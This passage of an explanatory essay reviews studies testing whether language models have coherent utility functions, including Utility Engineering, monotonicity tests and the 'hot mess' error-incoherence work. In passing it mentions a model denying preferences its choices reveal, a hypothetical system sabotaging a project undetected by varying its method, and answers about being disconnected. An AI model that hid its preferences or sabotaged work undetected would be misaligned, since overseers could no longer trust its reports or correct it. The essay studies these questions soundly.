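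Other studies he cites found more inconsistency. Wen (2025) made a model's spending much less consistent by giving it a role such as biotechnology expert. Paleka and colleagues (2025) found substantial contradictions between models' related forecasts, even when the models reasoned at length. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but fewer when models reasoned more before answering.

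A simple program that always spends half its money on each of two goods passes Afriat's test perfectly, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. If the goods are tickets that pay out if it rains and tickets that pay out if it stays dry, the program also passes Echenique and Saito's test. It chooses as if it had a credence of 0.5 in rain and logarithmic utility, although it contains no information about the weather. As Andrews stresses, a model could also pass with terrible credences and a terrible utility function.

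### Fitting utilities to answers

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500. The list included receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and a group of AIs becoming citizens of Japan. The prompt asked which state of the world the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and pooled the answers.

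They then fitted utilities to the answers, assuming that the utility of each outcome varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ². The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the kayak has a mean of 1, the parrot has a mean of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the kayak about 84% of the time.

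The fitted utilities predicted choices better for models with higher scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge that the study uses to measure scale. Those models were also more decisive and had fewer circular preferences. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle, compared with the 25% expected if each choice were a coin toss.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about lotteries. The gap between a lottery's fitted utility and the probability-weighted average utility of its prizes was smaller in models with higher MMLU scores. The same was true when the models had to supply the probabilities themselves. For example, the utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should be the average utility of each possible candidate winning, weighted by their chances.

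This test is more demanding than checking for circular preferences. The distances between the fitted utilities depend on how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, while those between von Neumann and Morgenstern's utilities depend on choices between gambles, so the two may differ. A small gap is therefore good evidence for expected utility, but a large one might mean only that the inconsistency in the model's choices doesn't follow the pattern assumed in the fitting.

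In another test, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60% of the time. That is far better than chance if there are many options, but the fitted utilities still failed to predict nearly 40% of the answers.

### Do the answers depend on the question?

Mazeika and colleagues present each pair of outcomes in both orders and pool the answers, which hides one kind of inconsistency. A model that always answered "A" would choose each outcome in a pair half the time, so the fitted utilities would make it look indifferent between all the outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues average out the effect of order, whereas Andrews would count it as a violation.

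They did test whether other changes to the questions affected the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They translated the questions into six other languages, rephrased them, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions after a long programming task. The utilities stayed highly correlated, but a high correlation across many outcomes still allows the order to change among those the model values about equally.

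The form of a question can affect a model's answer more than its wording does. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny having such preferences if asked directly, and they consider the pattern across many choices more revealing than the denial. However, the choices and the denial are both answers to questions, and neither establishes what the model would do if lives depended on it.

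Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested how models treat outcomes that differ only slightly. They took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each. A set of seven versions might range from a press that the government censors heavily to one that it never censors. The researchers kept only the sets that another model ranked in the intended order, then compared every version with each of 30 fixed outcomes, asking about each pair 20 times.

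A model should choose the fifth version over a kayak at least as often as it chooses the fourth, because the fifth is better. A set of versions passes against a fixed outcome, such as the kayak, if the share of wins never falls as the versions improve. The table shows the pass rates for six models with and without reasoning (the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers).

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
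|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average across all 16 configurations tested was 59.5%. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97% of the time, so they weren't confused about which was better. A failure can therefore produce circular preferences, in which a model prefers the fifth version to the fourth, the fourth to the kayak and the kayak to the fifth.

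Reasoning made every GPT-5.4 model more consistent, but it made GLM-4.5 less consistent. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent either, since GPT-5.4 mini did better than the full GPT-5.4. Ajayi and colleagues suspect that training a small model to imitate a larger one, called distillation, may make the small model more consistent. Their result doesn't directly contradict the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found, because Ajayi's study compared sizes within one model family, while the earlier study compared test scores across many.

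The two studies' results on consistency are also closer than they look. A set of seven versions has six steps, and if each step independently went the wrong way one time in twelve, about 59% of sets would pass. The seven versions also form 21 pairs, and each pair forms a triple with the fixed outcome. If every failing set had just one pair in the wrong order, fewer than 2% of the triples across all sets would be affected. That is not far from the under 1% found for the largest models in the earlier study, which mostly compared very different outcomes.

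A model also passes if the version makes no difference to its choices. If it prefers the kayak to all seven versions, each version's share of wins is zero, so the share never falls. This may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.6 did best. With reasoning on, its choices showed a clear trend across the versions in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest share of any model. An agent can reasonably care much more about one thing than another, but we then learn little from its choices about how it weighs small differences.

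Failure rates varied by subject. With reasoning on, the average pass rate was 89% for outcomes about life and species but 39% for those about personal freedom. Random errors alone would probably have affected all subjects about equally. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models reproduce the disagreements in their training texts.

### Are more intelligent systems less coherent?

The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. He had five colleagues rank 60 animals, people, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and six rank them by coherence, judging how far each one avoided undermining itself and how well a single fixed utility function would explain its behaviour. Living creatures, organisations and AI models that ranked higher for intelligence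 tended to rank lower for coherence.

Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot study because the group was small, its members had similar backgrounds and they disagreed widely about coherence. He also pointed out that people may think an intelligent creature's behaviour is incoherent because they don't understand it. The question itself combined different ideas, including whether one simple utility function can describe an agent and whether the agent undermines its own goals. Someone with a job, three children and a garden has many goals and may be hard to describe with one simple utility function, but needn't be undermining any of them.

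A less coherent system can also be more effective. A system that applies 80% of its 10 units of ability to a goal uses 8 units, while one that applies only 30% of its 100 units uses 30. In *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Jakub found Sohl-Dickstein's arguments reasonable but too weak to support their conclusions.

Sohl-Dickstein later joined a team that measured a form of incoherence in AI models. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

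error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". Suppose the correct answer is 10:

| The model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Share from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
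| 12 or 14, equally often | 9 | 1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 7 or 13, equally often | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |

For multiple-choice questions they used a similar formula for probabilities, and for programming tasks they recorded which checks the model's code passed. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025.

The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. This could be partly because harder questions take longer. But when Hägele and colleagues divided the answers to each question into those with more and those with less reasoning than usual, variance still made up a larger share of the error in the longer answers, although both groups were about equally accurate.

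As Qwen3 models got larger, the share of their error that came from variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose noisily on the hardest. In another experiment, the team trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest value of a function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, so they seem to have learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

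A forum post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the results on model size tend in the opposite direction. For Google's Gemma 3 models, for example, the share of error from variance fell with size on four of the five groups of questions. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted some of the criticism and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

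The share of error that comes from variance can also rise while a model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a larger one has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1. The share from variance rises from 20% to 67%, but the variance halves and the total error falls from 10 to 1.5.

### What variance reveals about a utility function

An expected utility maximiser's behaviour can vary from one run to the next. It may choose at random between equally good plans, as the warehouse robot could with the lights. A system with a fixed goal can also make different mistakes each time. For example, a chess player who always wants to win may lose one game by overlooking a knight and another by running out of time.

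A lack of variance doesn't show that a system has a goal either. The forum post gives the example of a broken model that returns the same answer to every question. All its errors would come from bias, but nobody would say it was pursuing the wrong goal.

Bias and variance are also measured against a target that the researcher chooses. The model in the table that answers 7 or 13 has no bias, so all its error comes from variance. But we would expect the same answers from an agent that wanted to be 3 away from the correct answer and didn't care in which direction. Similarly, a system that wanted to sabotage a project undetected might have good reason to do it differently each time. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can reveal about open-ended or hidden goals.

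Variance in a model's answers does count against the simpler claim that the model strictly prefers one answer and reliably acts on that preference. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer nearly every time to a question about being disconnected, so a fixed utility function that ranked one of those answers above the rest would have predicted its next reply poorly.

### The model, the run or the whole system?

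All these tests assume we know which agent we are testing. The agent could be the trained model, one run of it with a particular prompt, or a larger system of prompts, tools and several models. Any of these might be consistent when the others are not.

In the fruit example, suppose the user had told the model to shop for someone who loves bananas on the first day and for someone who loves apples on the second. Each day's choices could fit a sensible utility function, even though the two days' choices together violate Afriat's condition. Andrews avoids this problem by testing one role at a time. However, a model that passes the test in every role may still have no preferences that carry over between roles.

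A system can also be more consistent than the models inside it. Suppose a model's attempts to repair a program succeed 30% of the time, independently of one another, and a script reruns the model until a repair passes every check. The chance of success within ten attempts is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. The failed attempts may go wrong in different ways, but the script rejects them all, so the system as a whole behaves as if its goal were to pass the checks. Averaging answers has a similar effect. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers. They point out that this often won't work for actions in the world, because a system may be unable to undo an action before trying again.

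Combining consistent parts can also produce an inconsistent whole. If three copies of a model with different prompts vote on every decision, the system can have circular preferences even though no copy does. The same can happen when a company board votes on where to build its factory.

The pressure on developers to avoid waste also applies mostly to whole systems. A customer who pays for a finished program cares whether the system keeps working towards it, not whether the same model would make compatible choices when writing poems or booking travel. To predict what a purchasing assistant will buy, we should therefore test it with the instructions, tools and spending limits it will have in use. If the company changes the instructions, the earlier results may no longer apply, even though the model is the same.
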